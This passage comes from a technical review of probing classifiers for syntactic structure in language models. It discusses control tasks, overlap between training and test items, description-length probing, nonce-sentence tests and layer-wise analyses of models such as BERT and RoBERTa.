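The differences are small. Some of them may come from capital letters, which this version of BERT ignores and which can help identify names. But a completely random network would probably score lower than this one, which keeps BERT's learned input vectors.

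### Control accuracy also depends on the vectors

Control accuracy depends on the model being probed as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) trained the same linear probe to predict arbitrary part-of-speech tags from a trained GPT-2 and from one with random weights. The probe's accuracy was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one, evidently because words were easier to identify from the trained vectors.

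Hewitt and Liang had found the reverse with ELMo. Their linear probe reached 75.7% on arbitrary tags with an untrained network and 71.2% with ELMo's first layer. The results may differ because Hewitt and Liang's untrained network kept ELMo's learned word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's parameters.

Comparing selectivity between models is risky. On detailed chunking tags, XLNet's selectivity is 16.5 and RoBERTa's is 9.4, although their accuracies are almost identical. The whole difference comes from the control task, where XLNet reaches 74.6% and RoBERTa 81.8%. The reason may simply be that words are harder to identify from XLNet's vectors.

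Li and colleagues also tried to do without a separate classifier. They put a sequence of trainable vectors, called a prefix, in front of the sentence and the constituent in question, and trained only the prefix so that the frozen GPT-2 would output the right category. The accuracies on constituents were:

| Method | Trained GPT-2 | Random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 71.3 | 42.7 |
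| Probe with hidden layers, all layers | 82.1 | 45.2 |
| Prefix | 86.7 | 36.0 |
| Always the commonest category | 35.7 | 35.7 |

When GPT-2's weights were random, the prefix learned to predict the most common category and almost nothing else. Li and colleagues conclude that a prefix learns much less of the task by itself than a classifier does. But a prefix changes the computation in every layer, so its score reflects what training can get GPT-2 to do, not only what GPT-2's ordinary vectors encode. The prefix was also the best of the three methods at memorising arbitrary part-of-speech tags on the trained model, scoring 74.5%.

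### Test items that also occur in training

Memorising helps only if the test data repeat the training data, and many items in standard test sets do. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 of these test sets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*. They looked for test items that also appear in the training data, always with the same label, so a lookup table could label them. By their count, these make up 90% of the test items in the CoNLL-2000 chunking data and 45% of the constituents in OntoNotes.

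The 90% is hard to reconcile with this definition. They also tested a second rule, which guesses a label according to how often each label occurred with the item in training. This rule should solve at least as many items as the first, because if an item had only one label in training, the rule always picks that label. Yet they report only 58% for it on chunking. The 90% may therefore include items that had several labels in training. If so, the filtered test set described below contains mostly words that the probe never saw in training.

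Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the repeated items from the test data and scored the same probes again. Each probe received the average of the last-layer vectors in the span. They report the filtered accuracies and the percentage drops, from which the original accuracies follow:

| Task and probe | All items: BERT | All items: random | Filtered: BERT | Filtered: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking, linear | 92.6 | 67.5 | 81.4 | 50.3 |
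| Chunking, hidden layer | 94.7 | 74.2 | 84.9 | 50.2 |
| Constituents, linear | 71.7 | 46.2 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| Constituents, hidden layer | 79.0 | 60.4 | 70.6 | 49.0 |

RoBERTa's filtered scores are similar, at 84.4% for chunking and 62.8% for constituents with the linear probe.

Filtering the test set lowers the random network's chunking score far more than BERT's. The gap between them grows from 25 to 31 points with a linear probe and from 21 to 35 with a probe that has a hidden layer. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that probes on random vectors depend more on memorised items, since those vectors contain little other useful information. Adding the hidden layer raised the random network's score by almost seven points on the full test set but not on the filtered one, apparently because the probe used its extra capacity to memorise.

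The result for constituents is less clear. The gap between BERT and the random network grows by three points with the hidden layer but shrinks slightly, from 25.5 to 24.0, with the linear probe. So repetition doesn't explain BERT's advantage on this task, but it didn't greatly reduce the measured advantage either.

Part of every drop comes from differences between seen and unseen items rather than from memorising. A constituent that never occurred in training is likely to be longer than one that did, and a new word is likely to be rarer. BERT's 11-point drop on chunking therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to memorising. The comparison between networks is more reliable, because both are tested on the same items.

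These results make the low selectivity of chunking less worrying. A classifier tags about four out of five filtered items correctly with BERT's vectors, and half with random vectors. Arps and colleagues didn't filter their test data. If the PTB is like the CoNLL-2000 data, which also come from newspaper text, the 22-point gap they found on simple tags understates RoBERTa's advantage on unfamiliar words.

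Experimenters can also prevent overlap between the training and test words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, shares no words between the two sets. That would be difficult for phrase structure, since nearly every English sentence contains words like "the" and "of", but a test set could leave out nouns and verbs that appear in the training set.

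*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still gives each word an arbitrary label, as Hewitt and Liang did, but a control task can also target shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where the likely shortcut is a vector's position in the chain. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only which labels are common at each position.

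The same idea would suit LCA prediction, where a probe can often guess S just from two words being far apart. Shuffling the categories among pairs at the same distance would keep this shortcut but remove all other information about the category. The difference between the real and shuffled scores would show how much the probe gets from information other than distance.

### Whether the vectors can contain more than the sentence

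Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They define what a representation R encodes about a label T as the mutual information between them:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else, and processing can't add information about the label. If different sentences always get different vectors, processing doesn't lose any either, because the vectors determine the sentence. It follows that

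I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

The argument also applies to untrained networks, because a random network that gives every sentence different vectors preserves all the information in the sentence. The 31-point gap between RoBERTa and random BERT on whole trees therefore can't be a difference in the amount of information in this sense.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most powerful probe available because a weaker one underestimates the mutual information. They also consider selectivity a poor way to choose a probe. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing by selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

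Probes are usually defended as a measure of how easily a classifier can extract the information. A random network, for example, may preserve the whole sentence, but a linear probe may recover only half of the tree from it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable aim but object that nobody had defined ease of extraction properly. The number of layers in a probe is a poor measure of it, because a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is large enough.

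I(T; S) is also the wrong limit for a single vector in a left-to-right model, because that vector contains no information about later words.

In measurements by Pimentel and colleagues, the size of multilingual BERT's advantage over fixed FastText vectors looks very different depending on the scale. The labels of English dependency links had an initial uncertainty of 4.48 bits. FastText reduced it to 1.00 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.45. Pimentel and colleagues describe BERT's advantage as 12% more information, because the difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the initial 4.48. The same difference is 55% of the uncertainty that remained with FastText.

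### Measuring ease by description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that takes the effort of learning into account. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors x_1 to x_n, but only Alice has the labels y_1 to y_n. She wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If both already have a trained probe p, the cost is

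L = −Σ_i log2 p(y_i | x_i)

Sending a label takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.07 bits if the probability is 0.95. The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total also has to include the bits needed to convey it. One method, the variational code, adds the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and it needs fewer when the weights don't have to be precise.

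The other method, the online code, never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t_1 labels without a probe, at log2 K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

L_online = t_1 log2 K − Σ_i log2 p_i(block i + 1)

Here p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and it also receives the vectors for the next block.

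Suppose 1,000 words each have one of four tags. The first 100 tags take two bits each, or 200 bits. If a probe trained on those tags encodes the next 300 at one bit each, and a retrained probe encodes the last 600 at 0.2 bits each, the total is 200 + 300 + 120 = 620 bits. With other vectors, the first probe might use 1.8 bits per tag and the retrained one 0.2 again. The total would then be 860 bits because the probe learned more slowly, even though the final probe is just as good.

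The chunking results show why this could matter. More training data raised the random network's scores but barely changed RoBERTa's. Accuracy after training on all the data doesn't reflect this difference, but an online code would.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the constituent task of Tenney and colleagues, with ELMo's first layer:

| Vectors | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
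|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 75.9 | 1,149 | 1,181 |
| Random weights | 77.6 | 1,081 | 877 |
| Trained ELMo | 86.4 | 570 | 603 |

Over about 1.85 million constituents, the online code averages 0.31 bits per label for trained ELMo and 0.58 for the random network. Without a probe, each label would take 4.9 bits.

For constituents, accuracy separates trained from random vectors about as clearly as code length does, if one looks at the relative reduction in errors. Trained vectors cut the probe's error rate from 22.4% to 13.6%, a reduction of 39%, and they shorten the online code by 47% and the variational code by 31%. Voita and Titov argue that accuracy doesn't separate the two clearly enough, but for constituents that depends mostly on whether one compares the raw accuracies or the relative reduction in errors.

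Description length distinguishes real tasks from control tasks more reliably than accuracy does. Using ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.7% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on arbitrary ones, so the arbitrary tags appeared easier. But the online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the arbitrary ones. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe. Accuracy was higher on the real tags in only two of them, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

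Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt that probing needs this extra machinery. Once they had removed the repeated items, ordinary accuracy separated trained from random networks on most of their datasets. They also make a theoretical argument. For a simple model with p parameters and a large number n of examples, the cost of the model is approximately

K* ≈ (p/2) log n

The probe's complexity penalty depends only on the probe's size and the amount of data, which are the same for trained and random vectors. The penalty would then cancel out of the comparison, leaving only how well each probe fits the labels.

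The practical argument is stronger. The formula requires many more examples than parameters, a condition that probes often don't meet. Arps and colleagues' detailed chunking probe has over 1.2 million weights, while the PTB's training section has only about 950,000 words. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the model part of the code was several times longer for arbitrary tags than for real ones, even though both started with the same probe and number of words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their doubt to large datasets and say they don't mean it as a general criticism of information-theoretic probing.

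### Nearby words and deep structures

A probe can beat all these baselines on average and still fail on particular kinds of sentence. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures in probes for dependency links. They used BERT-large and two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

Their basic probe learns a matrix B such that, for two words with vectors h_i and h_j, the squared length of B(h_i − h_j) approximates the number of links between the words in the dependency tree. A fixed procedure then joins all the words of a sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance. An extended version also predicts the type and direction of each link. They trained both versions on about 12,000 annotated English sentences from the web and tested them on similar sentences and on 80,000 artificial ones.

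The probes were biased towards linking nearby words. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the extended probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". This happened less with BERT-large, whose vectors can draw on words to the right.

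Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. At a depth of ten, the probes did about as well as distances between the model's raw vectors, which require no probe training. But the distance between words in the sentence seems to matter more than depth. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, and the probe did better on such inner pairs than on the outer ones. The predictability of the words made little difference.

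The probes were still far more accurate than the raw vectors or a rule that links nearby words. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the failures. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which may bias the probe. The models may also encode syntax in a way that no linear map can capture, or may not fully encode these structures. The experiments can't separate these explanations. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) found that the effect of distance varies with the type of link, and links with similar grammatical properties show similar patterns.

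The concern about training data also applies to constituency, since short phrases dominate treebanks much as links between adjacent words do. The effect of distance doesn't apply directly, because distant word pairs are easier in lowest common ancestor (LCA) prediction, and the whole-tree probe only labels pairs of adjacent words.

"The mouse by the cat moves" shows where a similar weakness could appear. Its PTB tree is [S [NP [NP The mouse] [PP by [NP the cat]]] [VP moves]]. A probe can guess that the subject ends after "cat" because a verb follows the noun. It is harder to predict how many phrases open at the first word. Three open there, compared with two in "The mouse moves", and the evidence for the third is the word "by", which comes later. Arps and colleagues report no scores by depth or phrase length for their reconstructed trees, so it isn't clear how often their probes miss these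 outer phrases.

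## Testing on sentences that make no sense

A probe can beat the random-weights baseline by using what words mean, because a language model learns about meaning as well as grammar. "They ate pasta with forks" and "They ate pasta with clams" have the same parts of speech, but "with forks" belongs to the verb phrase and "with clams" belongs to the noun phrase with "pasta". Anyone who knows what forks are for can choose the right tree. If the model's vectors contain that knowledge, a probe can use it to label both sentences correctly.

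Researchers use nonce sentences, which are grammatical but make no sense, to test whether a probe relies on sensible combinations of words. The classic example is Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from 1957. If the probe still does well on nonce sentences, such combinations can't explain most of its score.

### Swapping words but keeping the tree

Arps and colleagues made nonce versions of the PTB with the help of its dependency trees. They first recorded three things about each word. For the example sentence, the records would be:

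| Word | Part of speech | Relation to its head | Relations of its dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | determiner | none |
| old | adjective | adjectival modifier | none |
| dog | singular noun | subject | determiner, adjectival modifier |
| chased | past-tense verb | root | subject, object |
| cats | plural noun | object | none |

They then replaced some of the words with others used in the same grammatical way elsewhere in the treebank. "Chased" could become "bought", which also takes an object, but not "slept". One possible result is "The quarterly dog bought opinions", which has the same tree as the original sentence.

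Arps and colleagues made one version with a third of the words replaced and another with two thirds replaced. They took replacements for the training sentences from the training sections of the PTB, and replacements for the test sentences from other sections.

In one PTB sentence, Mr. Vinken is "chairman of Elsevier N.V., the Dutch publishing group". With a third of the words replaced, it becomes "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group." The procedure also replaces function words, here "of" with "without" and "the" with "each".

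### How far the scores fall

The scores for RoBERTa, with accuracies in percent and labelled F1 for whole trees, were:

| Trained on | Tested on | LCA | Simple chunking | Detailed chunking | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 82.8 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 82.6 |
| One third replaced | Original | 81.1 | 95.3 | 90.5 | 80.9 |
| One third replaced | One third replaced | 79.7 | 94.4 | 89.2 | 77.8 |
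| Two thirds replaced | Original | 79.3 | 94.5 | 89.3 | 78.3 |
| Two thirds replaced | Two thirds replaced | 77.4 | 93.3 | 87.1 | 72.8 |

Training a probe on altered text and testing it on the original shows how much meaningful training sentences help the probe. A probe trained mostly on nonsense has little chance to learn that phrases about forks go with verbs of eating. When two thirds of the words in the training text are replaced, the tree score on original text falls by 4.3 points.

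Testing the same probe on altered text lowers the tree score by another 5.5 points. Since the probe hasn't changed, this loss must come from the test sentences. Either RoBERTa's vectors for these sentences contain less usable information about the tree, or the correct tree is less clear.

Scores fall most for whole trees and least for chunking. This makes sense because meaning often determines where a phrase attaches, and whole trees depend on attachment while chunking tags don't. The other three models' tree scores fall by 10 to 11 points.

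The random network loses accuracy on altered text too. These are the drops from the first row of the table to the last, with the random network's calculated from the reported gaps:

| Task | RoBERTa | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| LCA prediction | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Simple chunking | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Detailed chunking | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| Whole trees | 9.8 | 6.7 |

The random network's layers never learned how the meanings of words combine, but its performance still drops about as much as RoBERTa's on LCA prediction and more on chunking. Much of RoBERTa's drop therefore probably has little to do with its understanding of the sentences. Altered text is harder for any probe, for example because words appear in roles that are unusual for them.

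Trees are the exception, with RoBERTa losing three points more than the random network. That difference may understate the effect of meaning, since a low score cannot fall as far. RoBERTa covers 64% of the distance from the random network's score to a perfect score on original text, and 51% when two thirds of the words are replaced.

### Why the scores fall

Arps and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that even probes trained on altered text may still rely on meaning. A third of the words stay in place even in the more heavily altered version, so some sensible combinations survive.

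Some of the altered sentences may also be ungrammatical. In one example, "The company had sought" became "Half company did rejected". "Had" and "did" are both past-tense auxiliaries, so they can have the same record, but "did" needs "reject" after it.

The replacements can also make a different tree more plausible than the original. One PTB sentence contains "completed the acquisition of the publisher of Ms. and Sassy", where the phrase beginning with the first "of" belongs to the same noun phrase as "acquisition". The altered version is "completed all purchase at each bid after Aldomet and Sassy". The probe attaches the phrase beginning with "at" to the verb phrase, which counts as an error because the altered sentence keeps the original tree. But a person might well do the same, since an "at" phrase often goes with the verb, whereas an "of" phrase usually belongs to the noun before it.

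The amount of training data matters as well. Arps and colleagues report that the difference between original and altered data shrank as they increased the training set from 10,000 to 38,000 sentences. The chunking scores in their April 2022 preprint, which used the smaller set, show by how much:

| Task | Drop with 10,000 sentences | Drop with about 38,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple chunking | 5.7 | 2.7 |
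| Detailed chunking | 9.2 | 4.1 |

More than half of the original drop disappeared, although the test sentences also changed between the two versions. Memorising more words and their usual tags probably doesn't explain the probe's improvement, because that should have helped on the random network's vectors too. On altered text, the random network's score for simple tags rose by only about one point, compared with three for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's vectors for nonsense sentences seem to have already contained the information, but the probe needed more examples to learn to extract it. Even the smaller drop may therefore overstate how much information is missing from the vectors.

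### Real words and invented words

Before Arps and colleagues, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) tested recurrent language models on nonsense made from real words, without using probes, in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They checked whether a model gave a higher probability to the correct singular or plural form of a word than to the wrong one, such as for the verb in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark". A model could get this example right just by having learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't.

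To remove such clues, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and the same grammatical features, such as number and tense. They left function words alone. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". Their procedure doesn't check whether a verb can take an object, so "stays the shuttle" is odd grammatically as well as in meaning. The percentages of correct choices were:

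| Language | Original | Nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 |
| Italian, human subjects | 94.5 | 88.4 |

The human subjects lost 6.1 points on the Italian nonce sentences, almost as much as the model's 6.6. Since Italian speakers know Italian syntax, a drop of this size is weak evidence that a model doesn't. In some cases, people and the model made the same mistake. Given a nonsensical phrase that means roughly "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both preferred to apply "pedestrian" to the rules instead of the orchard.

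Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used invented words instead, in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took plausible English non-words from a database and added regular endings for plurals, tenses and so on, which gave them 1,361 words in 2,377 forms. They substituted these for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English dependency treebank.

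They trained two kinds of dependency probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One probe was scored on the percentage of links between words that it found, ignoring their direction and type. Its score fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words, but BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with positions.

The other probe predicted the distances between words in the tree, and its score was the correlation between the predicted and true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

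Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that probes use meaning to predict syntax, and that earlier results may have overestimated BERT's syntactic abilities. They didn't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the weakness could be in the probes. They wrote that a fairer test would also train the probes on invented words, but they didn't have enough of these words to do so.

Invented words remove grammatical information as well as meaning. A model that has often seen "cats" and "chased" has learned that one is a noun and the other a verb that takes an object, but it has no such information about a word it has never seen. A regular ending helps, but "-s" can mark a plural noun or a singular verb. Some of the 15.4 points may therefore reflect lost grammatical information.

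The way the models split words could make this worse. When a model split a word into several tokens, Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the first token's vector. Invented words are especially likely to be split, so their endings may fall in a later token. BERT's vector for the first token can still reflect the ending, but GPT-2's can't.

On the other hand, swapping real words can make the test too easy. Arps and colleagues chose replacements that had already appeared in the same grammatical role. The swaps remove most sensible combinations of words, but a probe can still use a word's identity as a good clue to its place in the tree. The random-weights baseline is therefore as necessary for nonce sentences as for ordinary ones.

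Arps and colleagues attribute their smaller drops to their use of familiar words. But they also trained their probes on altered sentences before testing them on altered sentences, which gave the probes an advantage. Maudslay and Cotterell trained their probes on ordinary text and tested them on nonsense, and Arps and colleagues didn't report results for that setup.

### Nonce treebanks in five languages

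In a follow-up study, *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) trained dependency probes on ordinary text and tested them on nonsense sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. They also improved the replacement procedure so that it changes only content words, matches grammatical features such as number and tense, and applies rules for each language. In English, for example, "an apple" becomes "a bicycle", not "an bicycle".

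Annotators, including native speakers, rated 78% of the new English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% of those made by the older method of Gulordava and colleagues. The figures were 73% and 10% for German, and 87% and 0% for French. The samples were small, with only 39 sentences in English and 30 in French. About a fifth of the new English sentences were not rated grammatical, so ungrammaticality probably still accounts for part of the drop.

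The table shows the percentage of words for which the probe found both the correct head and relation, with the drop on nonce sentences in brackets. It compares mBERT, a masked model, with mGPT, a multilingual left-to-right model. The last column gives results for mBERT's input vectors alone.

| Language | mBERT | mGPT | Input vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 (−8.3) | 53.4 (−13.5) | 29.9 (−5.9) |
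| English | 67.9 (−4.1) | 52.2 (−6.5) | 33.7 (−3.2) |
| French | 70.4 (−4.3) | 64.0 (−6.7) | 36.9 (−3.2) |
| German | 80.2 (−4.0) | 79.9 (−8.1) | 40.8 (−6.1) |
| Russian | 69.2 (−3.1) | 69.6 (−6.0) | 35.3 (−3.3) |

mBERT keeps most of its score in every language, which Arps and colleagues take as evidence that the probe relies on syntax. The comparison with the input vectors strengthens their case. Without any context, the average drop is 4.3 points, and for the full mBERT it is 4.8. mBERT's large advantage from context therefore survives almost intact when the words stop making sense together.

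mGPT loses 8.2 points on average. Arps and colleagues think the likely reason is that each of its vectors reflects only the preceding words. In ordinary text, familiar combinations of words make it easier to predict what comes next, which can partly make up for the missing context, but nonsense removes that help.

The evidence from English-only models is weaker. RoBERTa loses 4.0 points and GPT-2 loses 4.6, and if only the heads have to be right, both lose 3.6. The multilingual models also differ in size, training data and how they split words, so some of mGPT's larger drop may come from those differences rather than from reading direction.

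Arps and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the nonce words themselves, using perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | context))

If a model gave every word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20. A left-to-right model predicts each word from the preceding words. For a masked model, the experimenter hides each token in turn, and the model predicts it from the rest of the sentence. Nonsense raised the perplexity of all the models. It raised it by a larger factor for mGPT (left-to-right) than for mBERT (masked), but among the English-only models, it affected RoBERTa (masked) more than GPT-2 (left-to-right). Left-to-right models are therefore not generally more sensitive to nonsense than masked models.

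These results also allow a better comparison between real and invented words, because the English sentences come from the same treebank that Maudslay and Cotterell used and both studies trained their probes on ordinary text. RoBERTa's score for finding heads fell by 3.6 points on nonsense made of real words, while the three large models' scores for finding links fell by an average of 15.4 points on invented words. The studies used different probes and scoring measures, but the gap is big enough to suggest that unfamiliar words cause most of the larger drop.

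The score also depends on how carefully researchers choose the replacements. When Arps and colleagues matched only parts of speech, ignoring dependency relations, mBERT's English score fell to 59.2 instead of 63.8, roughly doubling the drop from ordinary text. Both versions are nonsense, so the extra loss must come from words that don't fit the grammar of their new sentences. Researchers who use loose replacements can easily mistake this loss for reliance on meaning.

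### Evidence from larger models

More recent studies don't always control for meaning. *Derivational Probing* (2025), which studies how syntactic structure develops across BERT's layers, lists semantic cues as a possible influence on its results and recommends invented-word sentences for future work. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to make nonce text on a large scale by shuffling content words that have the same detailed part-of-speech tag. The dataset is called "Jabberwocky", although it contains no invented words. Because the procedure matches only tags, it can give an object to a verb that doesn't take one.

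There is some indirect evidence for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of words made little difference to their dependency probes on these models, and suggested that the probes should therefore work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links. But they didn't test the probes on nonsense sentences, and even an unpredictable word in an ordinary sentence usually makes sense with the words around it.

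Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, used nonce words in tests of six models with up to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and looked for the neurons that most affected the answers. Some grammars followed the phrase structure of real languages, while others had artificial rules, such as inserting a word at the fifth position. The neurons that mattered most for the natural grammars also significantly affected judgments about nonce words, so their role doesn't depend entirely on meaning. But the ungrammatical versions of the natural sentences only had their last two words swapped, as in "a woman reads chapter a", so a model could reject them without representing the whole tree.

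Another way to control for meaning is to keep the important words the same and change the structure around them. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* does this with embedded clauses such as those in "saw the dog leave" and "saw that the dog left". A probe for distances in the dependency tree puts the embedded subject and verb closer together in the second kind than in the first, although the number of dependency links between them is the same. The pattern held in all 13 models when the main verb stayed the same. This check matters because different verbs tend to take different clauses, so the main verb's meaning could have caused the difference.

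## Which layers and neurons carry the information

The LCA and chunking probes of Arps and colleagues received the vectors from all of a model's layers at once, so their scores don't show which layers hold the phrase information. To locate it, researchers train probes on one layer at a time or let a probe learn how much weight to give each layer. They also rank individual entries of the vectors, which they call neurons.

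### A new probe for every layer

The simplest method is to train a separate probe on each layer and compare the scores. A 12-layer model needs 13 probes, because the input vectors count as layer 0. When Arps and colleagues did this, accuracy was lowest for the input vectors and highest for the middle layers. Accuracy fell in the last layers in every model and task. It rose more steeply in RoBERTa's lower layers than in BERT's, so a probe can read phrase information from earlier layers in RoBERTa.

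Probes do best on the middle layers in many other studies too. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers, including 56 probing studies that report which layers gave the best results, most often the middle ones. But these studies typically say the information is stronger there, without claiming that it is absent elsewhere, and they differ on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin. The evidence is also weighted towards BERT and its variants, which account for 58% of all the results in the review.

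Arps and colleagues found that single-layer probes on layers 4 and 5 of RoBERTa and layers 6 to 8 of BERT beat the probe on all layers at LCA prediction, but no single-layer probe did so at chunking.

The LCA result is odd because the all-layer probe also receives those layers. If its weights for the other layers were zero, it would get the same score. Its lower accuracy must therefore come from how it was trained, not from missing information. Arps and colleagues don't explain the result. A likely reason is overfitting. The all-layer probe has 13 times as many weights as a single-layer probe, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in the training pairs.

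Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the all-layer probe for detailed chunking is even larger, and no single-layer probe beat it. It also didn't have much more training data for its size. In the April 2022 preprint, where Arps and colleagues report the same pattern across layers, both all-layer probes had roughly six parameters per training example.

Another possibility is that chunking gains more from combining layers than LCA prediction does. A chunking tag often depends on the word itself, which is easy to identify in layers near the input, and partly on context, which is easier to read from the middle layers. Retraining the all-layer LCA probe with a stronger weight penalty would help distinguish between these explanations.

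### Why a peak doesn't show where the model computes something

If a linear probe does best on layer 6, the label is easiest to read there, but the model may have computed it in an earlier layer. As Pimentel and colleagues argue, no layer can add information about the sentence as a whole. A single word's vector gains information from its context, but that information may arrive in a form that a linear probe can't use.

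Suppose a word ends a phrase when exactly one of two entries in its vector is 1. A linear probe can't learn this rule. If each entry alone is enough to push the score above the threshold, both together push it higher still, even though the word doesn't end a phrase. If the next layer computes the answer and stores it in a separate entry, the probe's accuracy jumps at that layer, although the previous layer's vector already contained the same information.

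The drop in the last layers is just as ambiguous. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so earlier information tends to survive, but the additions can make it harder to read. Arps and colleagues attribute the drop to the training objective, which influences the highest layers most. Those layers produce the vector used to predict a word, which may make it less suitable for a phrase probe.

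### Learned weights and cumulative scores

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used two other ways to locate information. They took the edge-probing tasks, in which a probe labels spans with known boundaries, and gave the probe a weighted sum of all layers:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ), with s = softmax(a)

Here h_i^(ℓ) is the vector of word i at layer ℓ. The probe learns one number a_ℓ per layer, which the softmax turns into a weight. The single factor γ scales the result. The weights have a centre of gravity, which is the average layer number:

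centre = Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ

With three layers and a = (0, 1, 1), the weights are about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the centre of gravity is 1.27.

Their other measure uses a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, the next can mix layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. Each layer's contribution is the improvement in F1 when it becomes available:

Δ_ℓ = F1(layers 0 to ℓ) − F1(layers 0 to ℓ−1)

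expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

The sums start at layer 1, so they leave out everything the probe gets right without context. If the F1 scores for layers 0 to 3 were 70, 80, 84 and 85, the improvements would be 10, 4 and 1, and the expected layer would be 21/15 = 1.4.

In the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures put the tasks in roughly the same order: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and then coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing). Older language-processing systems ran these steps in a similar order, hence the "pipeline" in the title. In the 12-layer BERT-base, the tasks fell at about the same relative depths.

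The two measures can give different results about which layers matter most, even for the same model and dataset. For many tasks, most of the improvement in cumulative score came in layers 1 to 7, but the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think this is because a probe can predict many easy cases from shallow statistics in early layers, while hard cases need later layers. The results also differ because cumulative scoring measures only what a layer adds to the layers below it, whereas the weights are largest for whichever layers are most useful when all are available.

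The weights also call for some caution because neighbouring layers contain similar vectors, so a probe can often shift weight between them with little effect on its performance. And a layer with larger numbers in its vectors has more influence at the same weight.

### Challenges to the pipeline

The order holds only on average. Tenney and colleagues give the example "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes on the lower layers label "toronto" as a place. After the probes identify it as the thing that someone "smoked", the label changes to an organisation, which is correct because Toronto is a sports team here. In this sentence, the probes find the word's semantic role, usually a later step, before its correct entity type, usually an earlier one.

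In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) challenged the depth-based explanation more directly. Their probe, GridLoc, also accounts for each token's position, the training round and the random seed. They found regularities stronger than the order of the layers and suggested that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works. If a task's location shifts with such details, a small difference between two tasks' average layers means little.

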